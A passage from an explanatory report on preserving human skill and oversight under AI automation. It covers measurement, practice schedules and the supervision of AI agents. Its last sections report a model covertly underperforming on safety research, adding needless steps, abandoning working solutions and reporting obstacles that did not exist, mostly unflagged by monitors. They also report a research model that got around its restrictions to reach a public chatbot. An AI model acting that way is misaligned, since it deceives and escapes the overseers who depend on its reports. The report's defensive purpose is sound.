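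Asking users for a written reason is a stronger way to make them pause. An employer can test whether writing the reasons helps by copying the set-up of *Think Before You Accept* (2026), in which 65 students accepted or rejected each of eight AI suggestions for their writing, and another 65 also had to justify each choice. Both groups had to consider every suggestion separately, so any difference between them comes from writing the reasons.

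### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to do

A chatbot can reply to the same message with a question, a hint or the completed task. How its developer trains it to choose among them is therefore part of the tool's design.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, permits forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic wants Claude to respond differently if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. It also wants Claude to avoid being paternalistic or moralising.

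OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is human agency. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version adds principles for strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against both following instructions too literally and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

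Anthropic and OpenAI would probably want the same response to most requests. They differ slightly when a user has said nothing about learning. Anthropic allows Claude to act on a reasonable inference about the person's interests, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on having the model raise the subject and let the user decide. OpenAI's approach is safer when the model knows little about the person, but a model that raised the subject every time would be tiresome.

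These documents describe the companies' aims, and both companies say their models don't always behave as intended. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models absorb the principles.

The companies also have a commercial reason to encourage reliance. In its August 2025 statement *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI says it cares more about whether people get what they came for than about how much time they spend. It also says it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But people who can no longer do a task alone will return too. To distinguish them from other returning users, OpenAI would have to test what people can do without ChatGPT.

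### One request answered two ways

Suppose an analyst writes to an assistant: "This report counts 1,400 customers, but we only have 1,000. Can you fix the query?" The query combines the customer list with the order list, so a customer with three orders appears three times.

If the analyst wants the job done, the assistant should return a corrected query that counts each customer once, explain the cause in one sentence, and suggest checking that the new total is 1,000. The analyst can then use the report within a minute and has a way to notice if the correction is wrong.

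If the analyst wants to learn, the assistant could suggest picking one customer with several orders and checking how many rows appear. Once the analyst notices the repeated rows, the assistant could ask which part of the query produces them and let the analyst try a correction. It should show the answer after two or three failed attempts. It could then offer a similar faulty query, perhaps one that counts suppliers, for the analyst to fix alone.

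The best way to tell users who want to learn from those who just need an answer is to let them say which they are. An analyst might turn on a learning mode or write "I want to understand this". An employer could also give the assistant a list of trainees and the skills they are learning. If neither has said anything, context helps. A practice database suggests that the user is learning, and a report due in ten minutes suggests that they need the answer. A junior job title is poor evidence by itself, because junior staff also have deadlines.

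When the signs are unclear, the assistant can fix the query and offer to explain it. A learner who sees the answer could lose the chance to find the mistake themselves, but the next query will give them another chance. For someone on the employer's list of trainees, it makes more sense to start with a hint and give the answer if they say it's urgent.

### The objection that friction is paternalistic

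Many people have good reasons to delegate. An adult who asks for a translation has usually decided not to study the language just then, and a tool that responds with a vocabulary exercise overrides that decision.

Developers surveyed by Choudhuri and colleagues described work they would never have started without AI. With AI, one spent an hour automating updates that would have taken 80 hours by hand. Writing the program without AI would have taken about 30 hours, which the developer said was still too much to justify. Requiring the developer to write it unaided would have preserved no skill, because the developer would not have done the work. These figures are developers' own estimates, but the reasoning holds even if the true savings were much smaller.

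Small delays also add up. A clerk who waits 30 seconds for each of 200 suggestions a day loses 100 minutes. Few employers would accept that, and the clerk would probably look for a way around it.

The best reply is to add friction only to tasks that use a skill the user or employer has chosen to keep. If only 20 of the 200 suggestions involve such a skill, the clerk loses 10 minutes. The tool can format letters and look up policy numbers immediately, but ask the clerk for a first judgment on whether a claim is faulty.

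An employer has a stronger claim than a software company to make that choice for someone else, because it relies on the clerk to catch the tool's errors and pays for the clerk's time. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers could become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge. An employer that needs the clerk to judge work before approving it can reasonably require the practice this takes, if it also lowers the clerk's daily targets to allow for the delay. A company that sells an assistant to the public has no such arrangement with its users, so it should offer friction as a setting.

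This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because people can't always foresee which skills they will need, and a limit they set for themselves is easy to lift. In one Model Spec example, a user asks ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate cake, ChatGPT should check once and then place the order if they confirm. thezvi thinks users should be able to set limits that are harder to lift.

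For work skills, the single check seems the better default. An analyst may ask the assistant not to write a query until they have tried it themselves, then need one quickly before a meeting. The assistant can write it and show the analyst a count of these exceptions. Three in a month is little cause for worry, but an analyst who sees 40 has stopped practising and can decide whether the skill is still worth keeping.

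## Deciding how much unaided skill to keep and how to practise it

An employer has to choose which skills are worth keeping across a team. Practice takes time away from other work, so the employer should first ask what would happen if the tool failed and nobody could do its job. Sometimes very little would happen, and the employer can then reasonably let the skill go.

Suppose an insurance office uses an AI tool to find faulty claims. If the tool breaks down, the clerks don't need to check claims unaided if the claims can wait until it is fixed, if a second tool works well enough, or if the office can stop paying claims for a while without hurting anyone. Bainbridge made a similar point about plants that are easy to shut down. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, conclude that such an organisation may need little or no human reserve, provided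 the other protection is available in time.

These protections have limits. Two tools may make the same mistakes if they rely on the same faulty reference material, so the office should try the second tool on claims that the first got wrong. A family whose home has flooded and who need money for a hotel tonight cannot wait two days. People also can't delay or stop anything until they know the tool has failed. So an office that gives up unaided checking must still test the tool regularly on new claims, and someone, perhaps an outside auditor, must be able to work out the right answers.

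American nuclear regulators now make a similar allowance. On 25 March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission affirmed new licensing rules that reactor companies can choose to follow, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* describes plants that can meet the safety criteria without any human action, and whose safety features no credible human error could disable. Such a plant can propose how often its operators take their repeat exams, while other plants under the new rules must hold them at least every 24 months. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* still requires the plant to train its operators, test them and keep them familiar with their duties.

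### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

Where people have to take over from a tool, an employer may keep too little unaided skill because the tool is good. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, modelled this problem mathematically.

In the model, an organisation finds errors using basic evidence that anyone could interpret, the expertise of its staff, and an automated checker that sometimes stops working. Each source adds information, but with diminishing returns. If the checker already finds nearly every error, experts have few left to find. Under Gan and Gan's formula, the same improvement in staff skill lets the organisation catch about 143 more of every 1,000 errors with no checker, about 94 more with a weak checker, and only 2 more with a very good one.

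Skill fades by 15% per period unless the organisation pays for practice or training. The organisation decides how much to pay by weighing that cost against the harm from missed errors, including those it expects to miss when the checker fails. As the checker improves, the last hour of practice prevents too little harm to justify its cost, so the organisation cuts practice and its staff are less skilled when the checker next fails.

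The table compares three organisations that differ only in their checkers. In each one, the checker has been working for a long time and raises false alarms on 5% of sound work.

| Checker | Errors it would catch alone | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with the checker | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 44% | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
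| Middle | 80% | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 99% | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The best checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works, but lowers it from 75.0% to 21.5% at the moment it fails. People with no training in the task would catch 12.6%. The staff recover because the organisation immediately resumes training them, and after ten periods the gap between best and worst is about 6 points.

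These figures come from the model and weren't measured in a real organisation. Gan and Gan chose the rates of forgetting, the costs and the frequency of failures to illustrate the argument. The colonoscopy and pilot studies are consistent with skill weakening under automation, but they didn't test whether employers cut practice because a tool improved. The result also depends on expertise becoming less useful as the checker improves. Some tools make an expert's interpretation more valuable, which would give an employer a reason to keep more skill.

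The organisations in the table bear all the harm from their errors and foresee the loss of skill, so they aren't being careless. Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest, so organisations are right to prefer the better checker. When the checkers fail, however, the organisation with the best one misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the one with the weakest. If managers bore only 30% of the harm, the organisation with the middle checker would catch 23% of errors when the checker first failed, instead of 50%.

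An employer can prevent the worst of this by setting a minimum share of errors that staff must always be able to catch unaided. In this example, a minimum of half adds nothing to the combined cost of errors, practice and training with the two weaker checkers, and about 15% with the best one. Even with that increase, the organisation pays about a third less than it would with the middle checker.

A minimum also works better if errors tend to occur when the checker is down. For instance, a big software update might introduce new faults and also stop the checker from reading the code. An employer who assumed a steady rate of errors would then keep too little skill. A minimum avoids this problem because it applies to each error, whenever it occurs.

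### Why average uptime misleads

A supplier would report 99% uptime both for a tool that fails for a quarter of an hour every day and for one that fails once a year for more than three and a half days. Each is down for about 88 hours a year, but with the first the clerks regularly check claims by hand, while with the second they may have to work unaided for days after months without practice.

Gan and Gan compare two patterns in which the middle checker is down 20% of the time. In the first, failures are independent from one period to the next and last 1.25 periods on average. An organisation with no trained skill then gains the same from its first unit of skill whether or not the checker is working. In the second, failures last about 8 periods and follow about 33 periods of normal work, and the first unit is worth less than half as much while the checker is working as it is during a failure.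 The organisation therefore has less incentive to train people while the checker is working, even though that is when it has the most time to train them.

An employer should ask the supplier for the dates and lengths of past failures as well as the averages. The longest gap between failures indicates how long staff might go without real practice, and the longest failure indicates how long they might have to work without the tool.

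### Measuring unaided skill

To set a minimum, the employer needs a measure of how well people find errors without the tool. The share of errors they catch isn't enough, because a clerk who rejects every claim catches them all. The sensitivity index, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", also takes account of false alarms:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that a person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the person flags. The z of a percentage is the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area under the curve to its left. It is 0 for 50%, 1.282 for 90% and −1.645 for 5%. Spreadsheet functions such as NORM.S.INV can calculate it.

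Someone who catches 50% of faulty claims and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones has a d' of 0 + 1.645, or 1.645. Catching 90% at the same false-alarm rate requires a d' of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. A person who can't tell faulty claims from sound ones flags both equally often and has a d' of 0.

Suppose one clerk catches 80% of faulty claims but also flags 30% of sound ones, while another catches 60% and flags 5%. Their sensitivity scores (d′) are 1.37 and 1.90. The second clerk catches fewer faulty claims but is better at telling them apart from sound ones, and could probably catch more than the first by flagging claims a little more readily.

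Gan and Gan measure skill as the square of d', because the squares add when people combine independent evidence. They then subtract the score of people without the relevant training, which is 0.25 in their example. Catching half the errors takes 1.645² − 0.25, or 2.46 units of trained skill, and catching 90% takes 2.926² − 0.25, or 8.31. Raising unaided detection from 50% to 90% therefore takes about 3.4 times as much trained skill.

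The office can use the same arithmetic to check whether clerks make good use of the tool. If the clerks score 1.645 alone and the tool scores 2.5 alone, together they should score about 2.99, the square root of 1.645² + 2.5². If their combined score is only 2.5, the clerks are adding nothing. They may be deferring to the tool, or their judgements may rely on the same signs as the tool's. The combined score will also fall somewhat short of the formula if the tool only marks claims as good or bad, without giving a confidence level. If the tool's own score falls on new claims, it has become less reliable, even if nobody has reported a fault.

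The test needs new cases whose answers the tester knows for certain. If real errors are too rare, the tester can plant errors in sound cases, although the results then apply only to errors of that kind. The cases should also resemble those that people would face when the tool fails. If the tool is most likely to fail on an unfamiliar type of claim, a test full of familiar claims will overstate how ready the clerks are.

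### Accepting more false alarms

People can catch more errors without extra skill if their employer accepts more false alarms. In the model, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases unaided detection from 50.0% to 78.9% for the organisation with the middle checker, and from 21.5% to 50.6% for the one with the best checker. The skill needed to catch 90% of errors falls from 8.31 units to 4.26.

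Someone has to check the extra false alarms that the looser setting produces. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are faulty. At the stricter setting, clerks with a d' of 1.645 flag 25 faulty claims and about 48 sound ones. At the looser setting, they flag about 39 faulty claims and 190 sound ones. The office then has to recheck 229 claims instead of 73 to catch 14 more faulty ones. Staff may manage this for two days if the flagged claims can wait, but may find two months of it exhausting. The office should choose the looser setting in advance and have clerks practise it, because clerks who have always tried to avoid false alarms may find it hard to change during a breakdown.

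### How large the test must be

With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, a score of 1.645 has a standard error of about 0.25, so the true score is probably between about 1.15 and 2.14. Someone who seems to catch half the errors might really catch anywhere from 31% to 69%. Using 400 sound cases instead of 100 narrows that range to about 38% to 62%. Extra sound cases help so much because a person with a low false-alarm rate flags only a few in every hundred.

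A test of 200 cases can distinguish someone who catches half the errors from someone who catches 90%, but it can't detect slow forgetting. In the model, one period without practice lowers a score of 1.645 by about 0.12. Even if ten clerks each judged 200 different cases, the change in their average score from one test to the next would have a standard error of about 0.11, nearly as large as the fall itself. After four periods the fall would be about 0.41, which testing the ten clerks would almost certainly detect. An employer should therefore combine results across the team and compare them over long intervals, and shouldn't judge anyone on one small drop.

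### Keeping enough skill until help arrives

Staff who only just meet the minimum standard when a tool fails will soon fall below it if they are still losing skill. Retraining them at that point would take time to work.

Suppose the employer needs 1 unit of skill, people lose 10% of their skill per period, and new training doesn't count until four periods after the failure. If the staff start with 1 unit, they have 0.9 in the next period, then 0.81 and then 0.729. To have 1 unit left at the last decision before the training takes effect, they must start with:

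1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

In general, the starting skill is the required skill divided by s^(L − 1), where s is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before new training takes effect. The exponent is 3 in the example because staff lose skill three times between the first decision and the fourth.

For the 90% target, the rule requires 8.31 × 1.372, or about 11.4 units. At 5% false alarms, the staff would have to catch about 96% of errors on the day the tool failed to still catch 90% three periods later. They can start with less skill if they already expect a trained colleague to join during that time, or if working without the tool keeps them in practice, as it probably would for clerks who check claims all day. The rule is most useful where the work during a failure provides little practice or where people who leave take their skill with them.

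An employer who has listed the skills a tool demands will already have an estimate of the training time, but few employers know how fast their staff forget. They can estimate this by testing people before and after a period with little practice. Until then, they could try both a slow and a fast rate of forgetting. The starting stock rises from 1.17 at a rate of 5% per period to 1.95 at 20%.

### Practice floors for reactor operators and pilots

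Some regulators set a minimum amount of recent practice, called a practice floor. *Operators' Licenses* and *Pilot qualification*, both in the Code of Federal Regulations, set this floor differently for two American industries.

| | Operators of nuclear power reactors | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Least recent practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter | Three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days |
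| What counts | Holding a required position on the shift crew and being responsible for its duties | A real flight or an approved simulator |
| After falling short | 40 hours of shift work under a licensed operator, including a full tour of the plant | Three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot, including one with a simulated engine failure |
| Testing | An operating test every year, and a written exam in each training cycle of up to two years | Separate training and checks |

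The operators need at least 56 hours of practice a quarter, while the pilots could meet their minimum in an afternoon. Operators can't get credit for watching a colleague work. Otherwise, an employer could easily count attendance as practice, even though somebody who sits next to a competent colleague may never have to make a decision.

Ordinary shifts don't prepare operators for rare events, so the reactor rules also list events to practise. Operators rehearse a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power every year, and the failure of an automatic control system every two years, where these events apply to their plant. They can use a simulator. A plant can replace the standard list with an approved programme based on an analysis of the operators' jobs, much like the analysis that Hawley recommended for air defence crews.

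The minimum practice required of pilots matches less closely what they have to do when automation fails. They don't have to fly the takeoffs and landings entirely by hand, and the requirement doesn't cover the cruise, where the crew of flight 447 lost control. The rule is stricter for pilots who have fallen out of practice. They have to deal with a failed engine and land in simulated poor visibility, and the check pilot can ask for more before certifying them.

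The regulations don't explain why seven shifts or three landings should be enough. Some evidence supports counting recent practice. Gan and Gan note that in *Flying the needles*, recent practice predicted the precision of a hand-flown approach better than total flying experience did. But a count of shifts or landings measures skill only indirectly. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations borrow the minimum amount of practice, the regular test and the supervised return from the reactor rules, and set the minimum according to how many errors people need to catch.

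### Advice that nobody measured

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, found an increase in manual handling errors. In response, its *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, both in training and on ordinary flights. It suggested doing so when the workload was low and outside the high-altitude airspace where aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them.

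That exception is sensible, because airlines require the autopilot there to keep aircraft safely apart. It also means pilots can't get much practice flying by hand at high altitude on ordinary flights. They therefore have to rely mainly on simulators to learn the skill that flight 447's copilots had never learned.

Three years later, auditors found that nobody knew whether the advice had worked. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) examined nine randomly chosen airlines and found that only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide data confirmed this. None of the airlines' initial simulator programmes stated how long pilots should fly by hand.

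Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One told pilots to "fly the aircraft with the highest level of automation" and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. Its managers admitted that their pilots rarely or never flew in them. The policy appeared to follow the FAA's advice, but it gave pilots almost no practice.

Pilots' own accounts of how often they fly by hand do not show how well they do it. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, of whom 80% said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Using only basic instruments, they averaged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for takeoffs, below the FAA's standard of 4. Tests that allow automation can also miss weak manual flying. One pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the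 chance of an error.

The FAA replied that it had already strengthened training. Its new rule, which airlines had to follow by 2019, required pilots to practise flying departures and arrivals by hand, recovering from stalls, and handling the loss of reliable airspeed readings. These exercises are much closer to what happened on flight 447 than three landings are. The auditors objected that the FAA hadn't explained how it knew the extra practice would be enough.

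In 2026 the FAA still mostly recommends, rather than requires, hand-flying on ordinary flights. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) reports a second alert urging airlines to encourage it, and the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) adds guidance and recommended practices. The recent-experience rule still requires three takeoffs and landings but sets no minimum amount of hand-flying.

The nuclear rules have become more flexible for companies that choose the new licensing path. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Training, examination, and proficiency program* requires each plant to write its own programme for keeping operators in practice, subject to the Commission's approval, instead of setting a number of shifts. A plant can therefore match practice to the skills its operators need, but the plant and the Commission must judge how much is enough. Operators who fail their repeat exam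 must stop work until they have retrained and passed. Plants licensed under the earlier system must still follow the older rule, which sets a fixed number of shifts.

Either kind of rule depends on honest records. In September 2026, FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) ended exemptions that had allowed one pilot to fly certain Cessna jets designed for two. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that the FAA had found incomplete records, training on the wrong devices and falsified checks. The case did not involve automation, but an employer that requires a minimum amount of unaided practice could have the same problems. If clerks only have to tick a box to say they checked 20 claims unaided, a busy clerk may tick it without checking any. A log that records each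 clerk's answer before the tool shows its own is harder to fake.

### Simulators and surprise

Simulators let people practise handling failures that are too dangerous or too rare to learn from on the job. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review which found that, for specific medical skills, simulation combined with focused, repeated practice produced better results than traditional clinical training. They caution that exercises may not include the full range of cases that people meet in routine work.

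Simulator sessions can also be too predictable. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General describes a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced the same abnormal events in two forms, one highly scripted, as in much airline training, and the other harder to predict, as in a real flight. The study found that what pilots learned from the scripted events might not carry over well to real flights. Flight 447's copilots had practised stalls in scripted sessions.

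The pilots' rule also requires some realism in simulator practice. When takeoffs and landings in a simulator count towards the minimum, the crew can't use the function that moves the aircraft instantly to a new position. They have to fly there, which takes longer but makes them keep track of where they are, the skill that Casner's pilots found hardest.

An office can build a simple simulator from old cases by removing the tool's verdicts, leaving the irrelevant documents in and the missing pages out, and not telling the clerks how many cases are faulty. If the coding team has a practice system, somebody has to keep it up to date so that engineers don't practise on obsolete software.

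### Returning work to people at intervals

People can also practise on real work if some of it is returned to them from the tool. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in 1996, in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engine instruments. They had to notice when the automation missed a fault, and at first they were poor at it.

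Midway through the second of three 30-minute sessions, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In another group, only those who had been monitoring badly did so. Both groups then noticed significantly more of the automation's failures than participants whose engine task had stayed automated throughout.

Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the break probably worked by getting people to look at the engine instruments again. That makes it a remedy for complacency more than for deskilling. The experiment was short, and an employer can't assume that ten minutes would have the same effect on someone who has used a tool for years. Still, the result is a good reason to return work to people in small, regular amounts, since a single training week each year would do little for their attention during the rest of the year.

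Timing also matters, because people may do the work badly or resent it if the tool hands it over when they are already busy. An office could hand claims back to its clerks on quiet mornings and leave the tool on during the rush after a storm. The tool can still check the clerks' answers before the office pays any money, which protects customers and gives the clerks immediate feedback.

### A practice schedule for one team

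Suppose an insurance office has ten clerks and an AI tool that flags faulty claims. Ordinary claims can wait a week, so the office decides not to preserve the skill of checking them unaided. Emergency payments have to go out the same day, so the six clerks who handle them need to keep the skill.

The office decides that the six clerks must catch 80% of faulty emergency claims without the tool, and it will accept false alarms on 20% of sound ones. That requires a d' of 0.842 + 0.842, or about 1.68. If the clerks lose 10% of their skill per month, new training takes four months to take effect, and untrained people have a d' of 0.5, the reserve rule raises the target d' to about 1.95. At the same false-alarm rate, this means the clerks should catch about 87% of faulty claims in normal times.

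| When | What each clerk does without the tool | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | Judges 20 live emergency claims before seeing the tool's verdict, then reviews any disagreements | 20 minutes |
| Every month | Handles all emergency claims for one quiet morning, with the tool checking them before payment | 1 hour |
| Every quarter | Judges 50 new test claims, half of them faulty | 100 minutes |
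| Twice a year | Takes part in an unannounced two-hour drill in which the tool fails | 2 hours |

This comes to about 38 hours a year for each clerk, or a little over 2% of working time. The monthly morning takes only an hour from normal work because the clerk still gets most of the usual work done.

The minimum practice is two mornings a quarter without the tool. Clerks who do less, perhaps because of a long illness, spend three mornings checking claims beside a colleague who has kept up the practice, then take a new test. Until they pass, they can use the tool but don't count towards the six.

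Each clerk sees only 25 faulty claims in the quarterly test, too few to judge one clerk's performance. The six clerks' combined results measure the team's d' to within about 0.35, which is enough to reveal a serious problem. The manager combines each clerk's results over a year before judging them individually. If the team's yearly score is below 1.95, the manager adds a second morning each month. If it stays well above 1.95 for two years, the manager can try cutting the weekly exercise and see whether the score holds.

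The drills should also test the team leader, who has to notice the failure, decide which claims can wait and call in help. Checking claims doesn't prepare the leader for this. Gan and Gan give a similar example from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025 it more than doubled its reviewers but increased its area chairs, who weigh conflicting reviews and help reach decisions, by only 32%. Submissions per chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. An insurance office with six clerks ready to check claims could likewise have nobody ready to decide which to check first.

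The figures for this office are invented, and after the first year of tests the office should replace the assumed rate of forgetting with the measured one. It should also review the schedule whenever it changes the tool. If a new version catches more faulty claims, someone will probably suggest cutting the monthly practice mornings. The office can agree if it has found another way to get emergency payments out safely during a failure. Otherwise the clerks will need as much unaided skill as before, while their ordinary work gives them less practice at finding errors.

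## Preparing and testing the people who supervise AI systems

People who supervise AI agents are responsible for long chains of actions, most of which they never see, whereas an insurance clerk who checks an AI tool's verdicts handles one claim at a time. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 stock-market filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Code volume per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 level, and engineers increasingly direct and review work instead of writing it line by line. The filing does not define a contribution, so the 90% figure does not reliably show who made the design decisions.

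Engineers at other companies also have much more code to read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000. Someone who reads 400 lines an hour would need 25 to 50 hours to read that much, which is most or all of a working week.

### What supervisors have to follow

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what a supervisor needs to track: the agent's plan and reasoning, the tools it picks, the instructions it gives them, its exchanges with other agents and the work it produces. The supervisor is usually also trying to get a job done with the agent. Permission requests come so often that people stop reading what they approve, a problem Mitchell and her colleagues call approval fatigue.

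Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 experienced developers how they supervise coding agents. Most of the effort went into instructions and plans beforehand and review afterwards. Few developers watched an agent while it worked, and they relied on four shortcuts when they reviewed the result:

- They treated the agent's plan as proof of what it had done.
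- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's summaries and changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

These shortcuts save time, though some developers still read every line. But an agent can depart from its plan, pass a test that leaves out the important case, or even change the test. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is the most worrying shortcut, because the developer has no independent way to notice a mistake.

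Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them work. Agents now run for much longer, so a supervisor who waits until the agent finishes may have far more to sort out.

### A fault that looked like slow progress

In August 2026 OpenAI researchers noticed that the company's GPT-6 Astra model was doing poor work on some AI safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI's November report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, adds that the company's automated monitors had not flagged most of these sessions as misbehaviour.

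OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the task looked like research to make AI more capable, and about 10% when it looked like safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

The most likely explanation is excessive caution, because some safety research, such as training a model to evade monitoring, sounds harmful. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the gap was still 4.7 points after OpenAI excluded open refusals and cases where the model's reasoning showed it deciding to hide that it was withholding help. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI excluded every case with any sign of ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research. Open refusals would still have been much better for the researchers,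 who could have challenged them or used another model.

A supervisor without subject knowledge would have assumed that progress was slow because the project was difficult. Only someone who knew that a preliminary step was unnecessary, or that an abandoned solution had been sound, would have had reason to suspect the agent. One project was stuck for days, then progressed quickly after the researcher switched models. Anyone can try a second model, but a supervisor who thinks the delay is normal has no reason to.

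### Defining the faults and choosing the people

Preparation should therefore begin with a list of faults the supervisor must catch. "Review the agent's work" is too vague to train or test anyone. A team with a coding agent might start with these:

| Fault | Where it shows | What the supervisor must know |
|---|---|---|
| The agent departed from its plan | The record of its actions and changed files | What the plan allowed |
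| The code passes its tests but does the wrong thing | A case the tests leave out | What users need |
| The agent weakened a test | The history of the test files | What the test was protecting |
| The agent reported an obstacle that does not exist | An attempt to do the step by hand | How the system works and how long such jobs take |
| The agent used access it was not given | Access records | What the team authorised |

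*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for assigning this work. It distinguishes people who correct individual outputs as they appear, people who look for patterns over weeks, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. A single reviewer could not have shown that Astra did worse on safety research in general, because that required comparing many tasks. When Gaube and colleagues applied the template to hiring, they found that two people formally shared the supervision and that each might leave a problem to the other. Making one named person responsible for each fault would remedy this.

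The employer can then select supervisors by giving candidates finished work that contains some of the listed faults and asking them to find the faults without an AI tool. Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests that enthusiastic use of agents is weak evidence of skill at supervising them, because the participants who used AI scored poorly on debugging.

Training should mix past failures with examples of sound work. Trainees inspect the work and write down their judgement before they see the test results or the agent's summary. A trainer then shows them what they missed and where the evidence was. A warning about automation bias is also useful, but it does not replace this practice.

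Gaube and colleagues also say that a supervisor needs to be willing to intervene. Someone whose bonus depends on releasing a product on time has a reason not to find faults that would delay it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from its approval, and that employers drop targets for the volume of work approved.

### Limiting the workload

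Many supervisors do not want to approve every step. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred to check in at key milestones and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Thirteen of the 21 worried that a subtle bug would pass review, the most common concern, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code.

Fewer, larger reviews can satisfy both wishes if the agent presents its work in a form people can judge. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) suggests that an agent building a web page should show the page, and one processing data should summarise steps such as how it handled missing values. The supervisor should still check such a summary against the data occasionally, because the agent under review wrote it.

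The number of reviewers should limit how much the agents produce. Suppose four engineers can each spend three hours a day on careful review, and each change takes 20 minutes, so together they can review 36 changes a day. If the agents produce 90, the team has to decide in advance which 54 can go through with automated checks alone, or have the agents produce less. Otherwise the engineers will probably spend only eight minutes on each of the 90. The estimate should also allow for repeat reviews. The developers in Dhanorkar's study found that after asking an agent to fix one thing, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

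Under European Union rules, airport security staff who review an uninterrupted flow of X-ray images should not normally do so for more than 20 minutes at a time, and must then spend at least 10 minutes away from the images. Reading code is a different task, so the right limit may be different. A team can find its own limit by comparing how many faults reviewers catch early and late in a session.

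### Authority to stop the agent

A supervisor who notices a problem may still have to find someone with permission to act. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline during training got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. There may have been good reasons to investigate first, but an agent can do a great deal in that time. A test that recorded only the time to the alert would have made the response look much faster than it was.

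For every shift, the employer should name someone who can stop each agent without asking the project's owner. A drill can then measure the time from the first sign of trouble to the agent's last action. The team also has to know what state the work will be in after the agent stops. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some in both places and some in neither, so it should work in steps that people can undo.

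Supervisors will hesitate to stop an agent if a mistaken stop means losing a day's work or being reprimanded. One developer in Dhanorkar's study found that an agent rarely recovered when he redirected it, so he had to stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again. Saving the agent's work regularly reduces how much is lost when it is stopped, and managers can accept occasional false alarms as a normal part of supervision.

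### Planted errors and airport screening

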